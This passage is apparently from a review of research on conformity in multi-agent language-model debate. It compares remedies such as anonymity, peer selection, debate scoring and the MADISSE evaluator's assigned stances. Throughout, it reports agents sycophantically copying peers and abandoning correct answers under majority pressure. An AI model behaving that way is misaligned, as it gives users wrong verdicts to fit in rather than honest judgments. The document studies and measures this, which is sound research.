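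Base and tuned models may also yield for different reasons. If a document gives the answer as A three times and then breaks off just before a fourth answer, A is the most likely continuation. A base model that outputs A has predicted the text well and hasn't deferred to anyone. A tuned model might be doing the same, or it might have learned to agree, and its answer alone doesn't show which. A better test would compare the same model before and after training on human feedback, using real debates with room to reason and a self-reflection control.

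## What reduces conformity, and what it costs

When an agent follows its peers less often, it keeps more of its right answers but may also miss corrections. A useful remedy for conformity has to stop agents from abandoning right answers while still letting them correct wrong ones. It should also beat a majority vote or self-reflection that uses the same number of tokens. Hao and colleagues found that debate often fails to meet this second requirement, as did Bertalanič and Fortuna.

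Simple remedies such as mixed personas, fewer rounds, promised payoffs and prompts that encourage independence have proved weak or uncertain. Confidence weighting worked better but required extra training for the agents. Other researchers have changed the question, what agents know about their peers, which peers they read, or how a program picks the final answer. The most complete test so far is of a system that controls which peers each agent reads.

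### Rewriting the question

In *CONSENSAGENT*, Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) first ran debates between two related models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on six reasoning tests. For the GPT-4o pair, debate beat a single agent on five tests but lowered accuracy from 63% to 57% on the sixth. Between 21% and 42% of interactions met the researchers' definition of sycophancy, which covers copying a peer's answer without independent reasoning and swapping answers back and forth. In most of these cases, the agents quickly agreed on a wrong answer and gave nearly identical explanations. Copying a right answer wouldn't fit that description, so the figures don't show how often copying helped.

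The researchers also examined the failures by hand. They traced half of them to agents misunderstanding the question and another 40% to ambiguous instructions. Their remedy is therefore to rewrite the question during the debate when one of these things happens:

- Most agents repeat their previous answers and the group hasn't agreed.
- Most agents swap answers with each other.
- Agents adopt a peer's answer with an explanation that closely resembles the peer's.

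The researchers trained the rewriter, a version of GPT-4o, on examples of good rewrites. To make the examples, they gave GPT-4o a question, the agents' discussion and the right answer, and asked for rewrites that would lead agents to that answer. They tried the rewrites on three models and kept the one that worked best. During the test, the rewriter receives the question and the discussion but not the answer.

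In one example, agents must decide whether it is ethical to put metal pieces into a washing machine. The rewritten question includes instructions to consider damage to the machine and whether the act reflects negligence. This wording clearly points to the expected answer, "unethical". A rewriter like this may work out the answer and include it as a hint.

Pitre and colleagues report that their method outperformed single agents and standard debates on all six tests. The improvement could come from less sycophancy, or from rewritten questions that are clearer or contain hints. Giving the same rewritten questions to agents that answer alone and then vote would help separate these explanations. The method requires labeled questions for training, and each rewrite adds computation to the debate.

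### Hiding who wrote what

A much simpler remedy is to remove the labels that identify an agent's own answer. An ordinary debate prompt presents the agent's previous response as "your most recent opinion", followed by the other agents' opinions. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, instead listed all the responses as agents' opinions, in random order.

They extended their counting model of debate to describe the effect of the labels. An agent now adds one weight to the count for its own answer and another to the count for a peer's answer. When an agent and one peer disagree, the model gives

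chance of switching to the peer's answer − chance of keeping its own = [(old count for peer's answer − old count for own answer) + (peer weight − own weight)] / new total count

Suppose an agent has counts of 6 for its own answer and 4 for its peer's. If it gives itself and the peer a weight of 1 each, the new counts are 7 and 5, so it keeps its answer 58% of the time. If it raises the peer's weight to 3, the counts are 7 and 7, so it switches half the time, even though it hasn't seen a better argument.

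Identical agents are equally likely to hold either answer, so the difference in old counts should cancel out over many disagreements. Without labels, agents should therefore switch and stay about equally often. The researchers tested this with five models on four sets of questions, giving each agent one peer to read. Labels pushed agents toward the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and toward their own answer in the other two.

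The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-32B on questions in professional medicine. With labels, agents switched to the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept their own in 19.2%; without labels, they switched in 51.2% and kept their own in 48.8%. Ni and Zou found that some models gave in more when they couldn't see their earlier answer. The two results are compatible because anonymous debate removes only the label, so the agent can still read its earlier reasoning.

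When the same model answered the same questions with anonymity, right agents gave in to a wrong peer 64.3% less often, while wrong agents accepted a right peer's answer only 14.9% less often. Harmful changes of answer also generally fell more than corrections across the other models and tests. By this measure, anonymity is one of the better remedies, and it adds almost no tokens.

But accuracy stayed about the same, as Choi and colleagues' model predicts. They prove that if every agent is equally likely to be right, giving more weight to one agent's answer than another's doesn't change the expected belief in the right answer. The model doesn't explain why harmful flips fell so much more than corrections, a difference that should raise accuracy on disputed questions. Disputes between a right and a wrong agent may have been too rare to change the overall score, or the final vote may have hidden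 the improvement.

The accuracy comparison was between labeled and anonymous debates, so it doesn't show that debate is more accurate than a vote. Anonymity may also matter less in larger groups, because the labels affected Qwen2.5-7B less when four peers disagreed with it than when one did.

Hiding identities could do harm when one agent really is an expert. The researchers tried to test this with agents playing a doctor and a general assistant. When identities were hidden, others followed each of them a third less often. However, both were right about 80% of the time when answering alone, so the doctor was no more expert than the assistant and the test could not show this harm.

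### Telling agents which peers are sycophantic

Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, took the opposite approach by giving agents more information about their peers. Six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, discussed a user's answer to a multiple-choice question. Each agent said only whether the user was "correct" or "incorrect". It then saw its peers' verdicts and could change its own, for five rounds in total.

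The researchers first measured how often each model, tested alone, endorsed a user's wrong answer that it would not otherwise have chosen. They turned these scores into four labels, from least to very sycophantic, and showed each agent its peers' labels during the discussion. In two other versions, they based the scores on trial discussions instead.

The labels based on models' behavior alone worked best. They raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points over discussions without labels, and the smallest Llama model improved by 22 points. Most models switched to the user's side less often, and some switched to the right answer more often. The behavior-based labels also worked better than random labels, so warning agents about sycophancy doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

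The main weakness is that the user was always wrong. An agent that replied "incorrect" every time would have scored 100%, and the least sycophantic peers were also the most reliable on this task. If the user had been right, the same labels might have led agents to distrust peers who agreed for good reasons. A fair test needs to include users who are sometimes right, and to count flips toward the correct answer separately from flips away from it.

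Kasprova and colleagues note that their scores can be computed without the correct answer to each question, but someone must still know that the user's answer is wrong, which usually requires some knowledge of the right one. The scores also measure deference to a user, and an agent that resists users may still follow its peers.

Accuracy fell over the rounds in ordinary discussions and rose when agents saw the labels, so the labeled discussions probably did better than a vote using the agents' first verdicts. But the researchers compared them only with other discussions, so it's unclear whether the improvement justified the tokens used. The agents also never saw their own previous verdicts, which may have made them easier to sway.

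### Choosing whom each agent reads

An agent can't copy a wrong answer it never reads. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, built a system called DEAR that decides after each round which peers each agent will read next. It leaves the debating models unchanged and uses two small networks, one to select the peers and one to set how randomly each agent chooses its words.

The selector doesn't read the arguments. Another model turns each agent's conclusion and reasoning into lists of numbers, and the system measures how similar they are for each pair of agents. It then calculates

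weight on a peer = similarity to that peer / (total similarity to all peers + number of agents)

uncertainty = number of agents / (total similarity to all peers + number of agents)

Suppose one of three agents has similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to its two peers. The weights are 0.9/4.5 = 0.20 and 0.6/4.5 = 0.13, and the uncertainty is 3/4.5 = 0.67. Three agents who make the same mistake in the same words would have low uncertainty by this measure, so the selector has to learn from experience which patterns tend to lead to right answers. Its input also identifies each agent, so it can learn to favor particular ones. The researchers trained both networks on labeled questions, rewarding them when the group's final answer was right.

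In one debate, an agent correctly answered that a physics diagram contained three loops, while its two peers answered six. The selector gave the first agent nothing to read, so it checked its own reasoning and kept its answer. The other two each read both of their peers' responses. One switched to three loops in that round and the other in the next.

Wu and colleagues counted harmful flips and corrections separately. The table gives the share of minority agents with a correct answer that switched to the majority's wrong one, and the share with a wrong answer that switched to the majority's correct one. All the agents used Qwen3-8B.

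| Test | Harmful flips, ordinary debate | Harmful flips, DEAR | Corrections, ordinary debate | Corrections, DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

Harmful flips fell on all four tests and corrections rose. A prompt that only made agents more stubborn couldn't have increased corrections. The percentages may be based on few cases, though. The groups ended up right about 94% of the time on the school word problems, so there can't have been many right agents facing a wrong majority on that test.

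Some of the benefit could come from self-reflection, because a change to the majority's answer counts as a correction even if the selector has isolated the wrong agent and it finds its own mistake. The researchers tried a version in which no agent read any peer, which is close to a self-reflection control. It did worse than the full system, so reading selected peers does seem to add something.

They also compared DEAR with voting. Each cell in the table below gives average accuracy over four tests in percent, followed in parentheses by tokens per question in thousands. The general questions cover science, health and common misconceptions.

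| Method | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-8B, general | GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | GPT-4o-mini, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of three agents | 65.2 (4.5) | 68.2 (3.0) | 55.5 (2.0) | 68.9 (1.7) |
| Vote of 16 answers | 66.6 (23.7) | 66.9 (11.9) | 59.7 (11.1) | 70.3 (9.3) |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3 (33.5) | 65.5 (24.3) | 56.9 (22.2) | 69.6 (19.5) |
| DEAR | 72.3 (10.9) | 73.7 (7.6) | 65.1 (11.1) | 75.0 (8.4) |

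For GPT-4o-mini on mathematics, DEAR beat the vote of 16 answers by 5.4 points using the same number of tokens. In the other three columns, it beat that vote with fewer tokens. Ordinary debate used far more tokens than the three-agent vote and was never more than 1.4 points better.

This is good evidence that a controlled debate can beat voting, but the vote could have been stronger. The three-agent vote combined agents with different personas, while each vote of 16 used a single persona. For Qwen on general questions, the smaller mixed vote did better, so a mixed vote of seven or eight agents would better match DEAR's token use. DEAR also used labeled training questions, which the votes didn't. The same labels could help train a better way of combining independent answers.

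The gains shrink when the training and test questions come from different fields. With GPT-4o-mini, the system scored 83.5% on TruthfulQA after training on science questions and 76.0% after training on mathematics, compared with 70.5% for the vote of 16. On GPQA-Diamond, the system trained on mathematics scored 45.0%, one point above the vote of 16.

The approach also seems to work with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 62.6% on three mathematics tests with DEAR and 49.3% with ordinary debate. But that experiment used at most 100 questions per test and compared DEAR only with other kinds of debate, so it is still unknown whether DEAR beats a vote of equally strong models.

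### Scoring the whole debate

A program can also try to undo conformity when it picks the final answer. In *Free-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) warned agents that some peers might be adversarial and told them to change their answer only if it was clearly wrong. The program then scored each answer over the whole debate, because an answer reached under these instructions should be more reliable than one adopted to fit in.

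Each starting answer earns 20 points. In later rounds, an agent that keeps its answer adds 20 points to it. An agent that switches takes 25 points from its old answer and gives 30 to the new one. The program divides these later points by the round number plus one, so they count for half in round 1 and a third in round 2.

In the discounted coat example, the right answer, 192 dollars, starts with 20 points, and the wrong answer, 200 dollars, starts with 40. If one agent then switches from 200 to 192, the right answer ends the round with 20 + 15 + 10 = 45 points and the wrong one with 40 − 12.5 + 10 = 37.5. If the agent with the right answer switches to 200 instead, the wrong answer wins by 75 points to 7.5. The scoring therefore rewards switches to the wrong answer as much as corrections, and the prompt has to prevent the harmful switches.

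When three agents start out split between two answers and debate for one round, these weights always give the same winner as a vote at the end, unless an agent introduces a third answer. With four agents, the scoring can break a tie. If the split goes from 3–1 to 2–2, the original majority answer wins.

Cui and colleagues tested the prompt and the scoring separately and together. The table gives average accuracy after one round of debate on eight sets of questions.

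| | Majority vote after debate | Scoring the whole debate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 54.06% | 61.41% |
| Prompt against conformity | 55.73% | 64.43% |

The prompt alone raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and the scoring alone by 7.4. Most of the gain therefore came from how the program chose among the answers. Some of that gain may come from breaking ties better, since six of the eight tests used four agents, who can split evenly in a vote. A simple tie-breaking rule for the ordinary vote would be a useful control.

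The prompt also blocked some corrections. On MATH-500, weaker agents failed to switch to sound reasoning, so the full system did about as well as ordinary debate. On logic and knowledge questions, the scoring worked better with the ordinary prompt. The researchers suggest matching the prompt to the task, but users would need to know in advance when agents are likely to benefit from following each other.

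The researchers compared Free-MAD only with debates, although they observed that a vote on the agents' starting answers can beat a debate. When they simulated attacks that kept some agents from receiving their peers' messages, Free-MAD's accuracy stayed about the same and sometimes rose slightly. If agents do as well without reading their peers' messages, a vote on independent answers might also do as well, with less computation.

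### Learning when to overrule the majority

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) try to recover correct answers that lose the final vote, without changing the debate itself. They ran two-round debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions from six tests. The agents ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them. Overruling the majority in exactly those 175 cases would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

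The researchers trained a set of decision trees to make these decisions, using 22 features of each debate. Ten describe how the agents behaved, such as whether the lone agent kept its position throughout and how often others endorsed its reasoning. Four describe how the votes changed. The other eight are GPT-4o's ratings of the debate, such as the quality of each side's reasoning. The program overrules the majority only if the estimated chance that the lone agent is right exceeds a threshold.

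| Method | Right overrulings | Wrong overrulings | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |

GPT-4o recovered more correct minority answers but also overturned many correct majorities. Minority Sentinel did better by intervening only 48 times. He and colleagues argue that a language model used as a judge shares blind spots with the debaters, while Minority Sentinel's decision trees rely mostly on behavior. That may be true, but the comparison is uneven because the trees had labeled examples and a cautious threshold that GPT-4o lacked. Without the features from GPT-4o, the trees still gained 1.43 points.

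Minority Sentinel improved accuracy on all six tests, but the researchers chose a separate threshold for each test using the same labeled predictions on which they measured the gain. A very high threshold leaves almost every vote unchanged, so choosing the best one makes a loss unlikely. The best single threshold for all six tests, also chosen using the labels, gave a gain of 1.08 points. On the pronoun test, the improvement was one question out of 332.

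The gain also varied with how clearly a debate exposed mistakes. On school word problems, the program overruled the vote correctly 11 times and never incorrectly, perhaps because a lone agent can point to a specific error in the arithmetic. On everyday reasoning questions, it recovered only three of the 54 right answers that had lost the vote, and it wrongly overruled the vote twice.

These gains are relative to the vote after the debate, which already requires nine answers per question, plus a call to GPT-4o for each split vote. The researchers don't compare the system with a vote of nine independent answers, or with self-reflection followed by a vote. An improvement of one or two points could easily disappear in either comparison, since Hao and colleagues got a similar gain from self-reflection alone.

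## How a debate with assigned stances judges a summary

The remedies above are mostly meant to stop agents from abandoning right answers they reached themselves. Koupaee and colleagues instead assign the agents' opening positions in their evaluator, MADISSE (Multi-Agent Debate with Initial Stance for Summary Evaluation). Two of its four agents start with the stance that a summary is faithful and the other two with the stance that it is unfaithful, whatever each would have concluded alone.

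MADISSE has agents argue for each verdict, faithful and unfaithful, and compare their arguments. If it told every agent that the summary is unfaithful, they would find errors they otherwise miss, but they could also invent objections to a sound summary.

The even split gives each verdict two supporters at the start but provides no evidence about the summary, so the outcome must depend on the agents' reading of the document or on a leaning the model already had.

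### The steps of a session

One complete debate is a session, which runs as follows.

1. The program gives each agent the source document, the summary, a set of guidelines and a chat history. At this point, the history holds only one line per agent, such as "You (Agent 1): The summary is faithful".
2. Each agent gives a verdict and argues for it. This is round 1.
3. The program removes the stance lines, shuffles the arguments and shows them to the agents, who answer again.
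4. The session ends as soon as all four agents agree, and after three rounds at the latest.
5. If the agents still disagree, adjudicators read the transcript and vote. Each adjudicator reads the arguments in a different order.

This is a very light way to assign a stance. The paper's abstract describes the agents as "forced" to justify the imposed belief, but the published prompts contain no instruction to defend a side. The stance is imposed by a single line that looks like something the agent has already said, and this line is removed after round 1. After that, the stance remains only in whatever the agent wrote to support it.

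Every agent also gets the same 13 guidelines. Shared rules are useful because two agents can agree on what a document states but disagree on, for example, whether an obvious inference counts as support. But the wording alone can change verdicts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three GPT-5.5 agents, a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Rewriting the skeptic's prompt raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2% on 120 claims. The new prompt told the skeptic not to reject paraphrases or direct inferences, and to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. All seven additional correct verdicts were on claims where the panel had previously abstained.

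The gain was similar on another 120 claims, but the rewrite was the best of seven alternatives, and the first result isn't statistically significant after correcting for that. Even so, a fair comparison between MADISSE and a single model should give the single model the same 13 guidelines, because otherwise some of the difference could come from the instructions.

Ji also gives a reason to shuffle the arguments. The three agents first answered independently and then read one another's arguments, and Ji ran each debate in all six speaking orders. Panels leaned toward rejecting the claim when the skeptic spoke first and toward accepting it when the advocate did. The best and worst orders differed by 1.6 to 4 percentage points on five sets of claims and by 8 points on a set of scientific claims. Shuffling keeps this effect from always favoring the same side, though it can't remove it from any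 one debate.

### One summary in three sessions

MADISSE runs three sessions in parallel on the same summary and can combine their verdicts in two ways. The debate vote takes the majority of the three session verdicts. The agent vote counts the final verdicts of all 12 agents.

Suppose a newspaper reports that the town library will close on March 3 for about six months while builders replace its roof, which is 60 years old and leaks. The article also gives the cost. The summary reads: "The library will close on March 3 for about six months while builders replace its storm-damaged roof." The article supports everything in the summary except the storm damage.

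In each session, Agents 1 and 3 are assigned the stance that the summary is faithful, and Agents 2 and 4 the stance that it is unfaithful. In the first session, Agents 1 and 3 point out that the date, the length of the closure and the new roof all match the article. Agent 2 objects that the article never mentions a storm. Agent 4 objects that the summary leaves out the cost, which is true but doesn't make the summary unfaithful. In round 2, Agents 1 and 3 check the article for the storm, don't find it and change their verdict. Agent 4 drops its complaint about the cost and adopts Agent 2's objection. All four now correctly agree that the summary is unfaithful, so the session ends.

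In the second session, Agent 2 raises the same objection, but Agent 3 has confidently argued that a leaking roof is a storm-damaged roof. Agent 4 accepts this in round 2, which leaves Agent 2 alone against three peers. Agent 2 concedes in round 3, and the session ends with a unanimous verdict of "faithful" without an adjudicator reading the debate.

The third session ends with three agents against Agent 3, which still argues that the leak implies a storm. The adjudicators read the transcript, and most decide that the leak doesn't imply one.

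| Session | Final verdicts of the agents | How it ends | Session verdict | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 unfaithful | Agreement in round 2 | Unfaithful | 8 |
| 2 | 4 faithful | Agreement in round 3 | Faithful | 12 |
| 3 | 3 unfaithful, 1 faithful | Adjudicators vote | Unfaithful | 12, plus the adjudicators |

Both ways of voting give the right result here. The debate vote is two to one for "unfaithful", and the agent vote is seven to five.

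The debate vote and the agent vote can also disagree. If one session ends with all four agents choosing "unfaithful" and the other two end in even splits that the adjudicators settle as "faithful", the debate vote is two to one for "faithful" while the agent vote is eight to four for "unfaithful". The agent vote gives more weight to sessions that end in agreement, which helps when agents agree because the evidence is clear but does harm when they have followed one another. It can also end in a six-to-six tie, which can't happen with three session verdicts.

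### The number of model calls

Each agent's answer in each round takes one call to the model. A session therefore needs four calls if everyone agrees in round 1 and 12 if the debate runs for three rounds, so three sessions need between 12 and 36. Koupaee and colleagues don't state how many adjudicators they use, but *k* adjudicators per session would add at most 3*k* calls. With three per session, for example, the library summary would take 35 calls, and no summary would take more than 45.

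The sessions can run at the same time, so a user doesn't have to wait three times as long. They can still use many tokens, because each agent needs the document in every round and the later rounds add the other agents' arguments. A majority vote with the same number of calls could use dozens of independent verdicts.

It is unclear how much the later rounds contribute. Ji measured how far each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything said in round 1, with 0 meaning no difference. The median was 0.068, so most arguments added very little. Reading the earlier discussion still seemed to help on one set of claims from Wikipedia, where panels with the full history scored 83.6% and panels without it scored 78.8%. Perhaps agents benefit when another agent points out a detail, even if they add nothing new themselves. In the library example, only one agent has to notice the storm,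 as long as the others then check the article.

### Where conformity can enter

An agent can conform to its assigned stance before it reads any argument, because the line "You (Agent 1): The summary is faithful" attributes a verdict to the agent, which may repeat it just to stay consistent. Kumarappan and Mujoo's tuned Llama model yielded most often to text marked as its own earlier replies. That text contained full arguments, so a single line probably has a weaker effect. MADISSE depends on the line having some effect, because an agent that ignored it would give its own verdict in round 1, and the debate could start without any disagreement.

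An agent may also keep its assigned stance after the line that assigned it is gone. Agents can become anchored to their earlier answers when they see them, as in Qian's debates, so an agent that wrote a convincing defense of the summary in round 1 may still be defending it in round 3. Koupaee and colleagues found debates in which no agent had left its assigned stance after three rounds. A two-to-two split at the end can therefore mean that the evidence is balanced, or only that all four agents kept their assigned stances.

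Peer pressure has the opposite effect. At the start, each agent has one ally and two opponents, but the first agent to switch creates a majority of three. Hao and colleagues found that an agent left alone is likely to give way even if it is right. In the second session, Agent 2 is left alone and drops a sound objection that it could have defended by pointing to the article.

When disagreement lasts, Koupaee and colleagues also instruct agents to be more open to the others' views. Their published prompts don't include this instruction, so it is hard to tell how strongly it pushes agents to agree. It could help Agent 3 drop its weak inference about the storm, but it could just as easily make Agent 2 drop its correct objection. It also makes unanimity more likely, and a unanimous session never reaches the adjudicators.

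A change of verdict is harder to interpret here than in a debate with starting answers. Suppose the model would judge the library summary unfaithful by itself. If Agent 1 switches from "faithful" to "unfaithful", Agent 2's arguments may have influenced it, or it may only have returned to the model's own verdict once the stance line was gone. A switch by Agent 2 from "unfaithful" to "faithful" is a much clearer sign of peer influence, because it goes against both the assigned stance and the verdict the model would reach alone.

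Researchers could separate these cases by recording each agent's verdict before assigning any stance. They could also add a version of the self-reflection control in which the program removes the stance line after round 1 and asks the agent to answer again without seeing any peer's answer. An agent that returns to its original verdict in that condition doesn't need a debate to do so. Running the same debates with and without the instruction to be more open would show whether the instruction produces more corrections or more harmful flips.

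### How parallel sessions contain an error

*Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes two ways a discussion can fail on a question that a single agent gets right. A judge may pick the wrong side, particularly when the agents are tied, or agents with the right answer may switch to a wrong one. The second failure is more common and can happen even when most agents start out right. Koupaee and colleagues cite both as reasons for running several sessions.

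An agent can't read anything from another session, so a bad argument can persuade at most four of the 12 agents. In the library example, Agent 3's claim about the leaking roof persuades the agents in the second session but can't reach those in the first. The second session's wrong verdict is only one of three, so it loses the debate vote. A mistaken group of adjudicators has an equally limited effect. Keeping sessions separate matters most when one ends in a false agreement, because nothing else in the procedure checks it.

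The benefit depends on how independent the sessions' mistakes are. If each session is wrong on 20% of summaries and the mistakes are unrelated, the debate vote is wrong only when at least two sessions fail together:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

So the error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%. Now suppose the model always misreads the same one summary in ten, and each session fails at random on one in nine of the others. Each session is still wrong 20% of the time, but the debate vote is now wrong on about 13.1% of summaries. Adding more sessions cannot bring this below 10%, because every session would misread that same tenth of the summaries.

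Sessions that use the same model, document and guidelines are likely to share some mistakes. Ji tested the original prompts and seven alternatives on the same 120 claims, and the panel got 49 of them wrong every time. It rejected 40 of those 49 even though the evidence supported them. Ji also measured how strongly the agents' errors coincided, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two agents always err on the same claims. The advocate and the domain expert scored between 0.67 and 0.93, depending on the set of claims. The skeptic and the advocate ranged from 0.29 on one set to 0.98 on another, so asking agents to look for different things only sometimes made their errors more independent.

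Agents in one panel read each other's arguments, which may explain part of that overlap and wouldn't affect separate sessions. This influence is a less likely explanation for the 49 persistent errors. Running parallel sessions should work well when a mistake happens to spread in one debate, but poorly when the model consistently overlooks an unsupported detail. Using different models in different sessions might help catch such details.

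### Agents that must defend their side

Other designers use assigned stances more strictly. In *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) first ask an agent, for every possible answer, why that answer is correct. A critic then tries to persuade each agent that its answer is wrong, and the agent is told to refute the critic. A judge reads all the exchanges and decides. *Debating Truth* (2025) has two debaters argue opposite sides of a claim before a moderator. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi use advocates who defend answers before a judge and sometimes a jury.

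In this kind of debate, Agent 3 would have to keep defending the summary's claim of a storm-damaged roof even after noticing that the article mentions no storm. Agent 2 would also have to keep up its objection, so peer pressure couldn't remove the correct argument from the debate, as it does in the second session. The judge would always get a case for each side. However, the agents' final positions carry little information when their stances are assigned, and the verdict depends entirely on the judge. *Debating Truth* accordingly describes extra training for its moderator.

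Agents told to hold a position don't always do so, however. Fang and colleagues had agents defend "true" and "false" on the same factual claims and told them to maintain their stance. After a single exchange with their critics, the two agents agreed in more than half of the cases. The agent with the wrong answer gave way about 10 percentage points more often, which suggests that a false position is somewhat harder to defend, but agents with the right answer also gave way in many cases. If agents yield this often when told not to, one removable line in a chat history is unlikely to keep them to their stance for long, and MADISSE's debates probably depend much more on what the agents write in round 1 than on the stance itself.

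## What assigned stances do to the detection of errors

Koupaee and colleagues tested MADISSE on four collections of summaries that human annotators had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. MeetingBank (meetings) and MediaSum (media interviews) come from the TofuEval benchmark, and CNN and XSum (both news) come from the AggreFact benchmark. The paper reports percentages, which convert almost exactly into whole numbers of summaries.

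| Collection | Unfaithful summaries | Faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|
| MeetingBank | 98 | 168 |
| MediaSum | 116 | 150 |
| CNN | 57 | 501 |
| XSum | 273 | 285 |

### Accuracy with and without stances

The main experiments used Llama 3 70B. One baseline has the model judge each summary once. Another, called self-consistency, has it judge each summary several times and takes the majority verdict. A third runs the MADISSE debate without assigning stances, so the agents begin with their own verdicts. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

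| Evaluator | MeetingBank | MediaSum | CNN | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.2 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 68.1 |
| Self-consistency | 69.1 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| Debate without stances | 69.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 70.2 |
| Debate with stances, one session | 75.1 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 75.1 |
| Three sessions, debate vote | 77.4 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| Three sessions, agent vote | 78.1 | 69.3 | 69.1 | 73.6 |

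Averaged over the four collections, debate without stances scored 65.7%, barely above self-consistency at 65.4%. Assigning stances raised the average to 70.9%, and running three parallel sessions with a debate vote raised it to 72.9%. Asking the single model to reason step by step gained about three points at most.

The collections are small, so each of these accuracies has a margin of error of roughly four to seven points. No single gain from the stances is much larger than that. But the differences are all in the same direction, and every evaluator judged the same summaries, so the improvement in balanced accuracy is probably real.

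Some of the single-session figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the accuracy on MediaSum as 66.6% in one table and 68.06% in another. On XSum, the published error rates imply an accuracy of 71.9%, not the reported 75.1%, so it is unclear whether parallel sessions helped there. The error rates for three sessions with a debate vote match the reported accuracies on all four collections.

Stances also brought the verdicts closer to those of the annotators on most collections. On MeetingBank, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.40 without stances to 0.50 with them, and to 0.57 with three sessions and an agent vote. When the evaluators judged MeetingBank one sentence at a time, however, a session with stances had a higher balanced accuracy than the single model (79.7% against 75.6%) but almost the same alpha (0.53 against 0.52).

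### Results with smaller models

Koupaee and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-4o-mini but left out the stance-free debate. Self-consistency used 40 answers per summary, close to the number of calls three full sessions need.

| GPT-4o-mini | MeetingBank | MediaSum | CNN | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 69.3 | 62.1 | 58.2 | 72.0 |
| Self-consistency | 68.6 | 65.5 | 56.4 | 74.6 |
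| Debate with stances, one session | 74.4 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 72.9 |
| Three sessions, debate vote | 77.8 | 72.9 | 71.3 | 74.5 |

On XSum, 40 independent answers did as well as the best debate. On the other three datasets, three debate sessions beat self-consistency by 7 to 15 points, so the extra calls can't explain the whole gain.

On CNN, one session with stances raised balanced accuracy from 58.2% for a single answer to 70.8%, but agreement with the annotators (alpha) fell from 0.22 to 0.13. CNN has about nine faithful summaries for every unfaithful one, so even a modest rise in the false positive rate produces many wrong verdicts. With three sessions, alpha rose to 0.33.

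The smaller Llama 3 8B was tested only on MediaSum. By itself it caught 16 of the 116 unfaithful summaries and raised 4 false alarms. One session with stances caught 64 but raised 56 false alarms, and three sessions with a debate vote caught 42 and raised 15. Balanced accuracy rose from 55.6% to 58.9% and then to 63.1%. A score of 63.1% is higher than the 70B model's single-model baselines and equal to its score in debate without stances.

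### Changing the balance of stances

In the most informative experiment, Koupaee and colleagues varied how many agents began on each side, using Llama 3 70B on MediaSum. Besides the usual four agents, they tried groups of five in which most agents began with one verdict or the other.

| Stances at the start | Errors caught, of 116 | False alarms, of 150 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 2 | 63.1% |
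| 3 "faithful", 2 "unfaithful" | 33 | 6 | 62.2% |
| 2 "faithful", 2 "unfaithful" | 64 | 21 | 70.6% |
| 2 "faithful", 3 "unfaithful" | 73 | 35 | 69.8% |

The three groups with assigned stances ran in parallel sessions, while the group without stances seems to have had only one session. This difference matters little here, because a single session with balanced stances caught 62 errors and raised 26 false alarms.

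The two groups of five used the same model and summaries and differed only in the stance of one agent. Switching that agent from "faithful" to "unfaithful" raised the number of errors caught from 33 to 73 and the number of false alarms from 6 to 35. The final verdict therefore depends heavily on which side the designer gives the majority.

Adding a third "faithful" agent to the balanced group cut the errors caught from 64 to 33, about the same as with no stances. This complicates the usual explanation that stances help by getting someone to look for errors, because two agents assigned "unfaithful" should then find about the same errors whether two or three agents oppose them. The two critics may still have found the errors but failed to persuade the others, or given way themselves, which would fit the harmful flips of outnumbered agents in other debates. One could settle this by counting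 in the transcripts how often a correct objection appeared in round 1 and was gone by the end.

Without assigned stances, the agents behaved much like a group with a "faithful" majority. Llama 3 70B strongly tends to judge summaries faithful, and by itself it caught only 16 errors on MediaSum. So most agents in these debates probably begin by agreeing that the summary is faithful and have little to discuss.

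Koupaee and colleagues conclude that balanced stances work best, and these did give the highest balanced accuracy. But their lead over an "unfaithful" majority was only 0.8 points, far too small to establish which works better from 266 summaries. The "unfaithful" majority caught nine more errors than balanced stances did and raised 14 more false alarms.

### What the extra alarms cost

How much false alarms matter depends on how common errors are. On CNN, the single model flagged 16 summaries, of which 12 were unfaithful. One session with stances flagged 48, of which 25 were unfaithful. It caught 13 more real errors but raised 19 more false alarms, and the share of correct flags fell from 75% to 52%. Parallel sessions didn't help on this collection, where the debate vote caught the same 25 errors with 29 false alarms instead of 23.

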